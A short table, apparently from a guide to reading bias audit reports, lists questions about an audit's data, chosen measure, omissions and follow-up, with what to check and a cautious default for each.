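| Whose data? | Whether the records are real decisions, from which employer or agency, with the number of people in each group and the number whose group is unknown | Assume that the data may describe other people |
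| Which measure? | Why the auditor chose it, whether this was before seeing the results, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected | Don't take "no disparity found" to mean that there is none |
| What did the audit leave out? | The products, groups and steps not tested, and any access the company refused | Treat anything the report doesn't mention as untested |
| What must happen next? | Who must fix each problem, by what date, when the auditor will test again and which changes would end the audit's validity | Ask the company what it has changed since the audit, and for proof |
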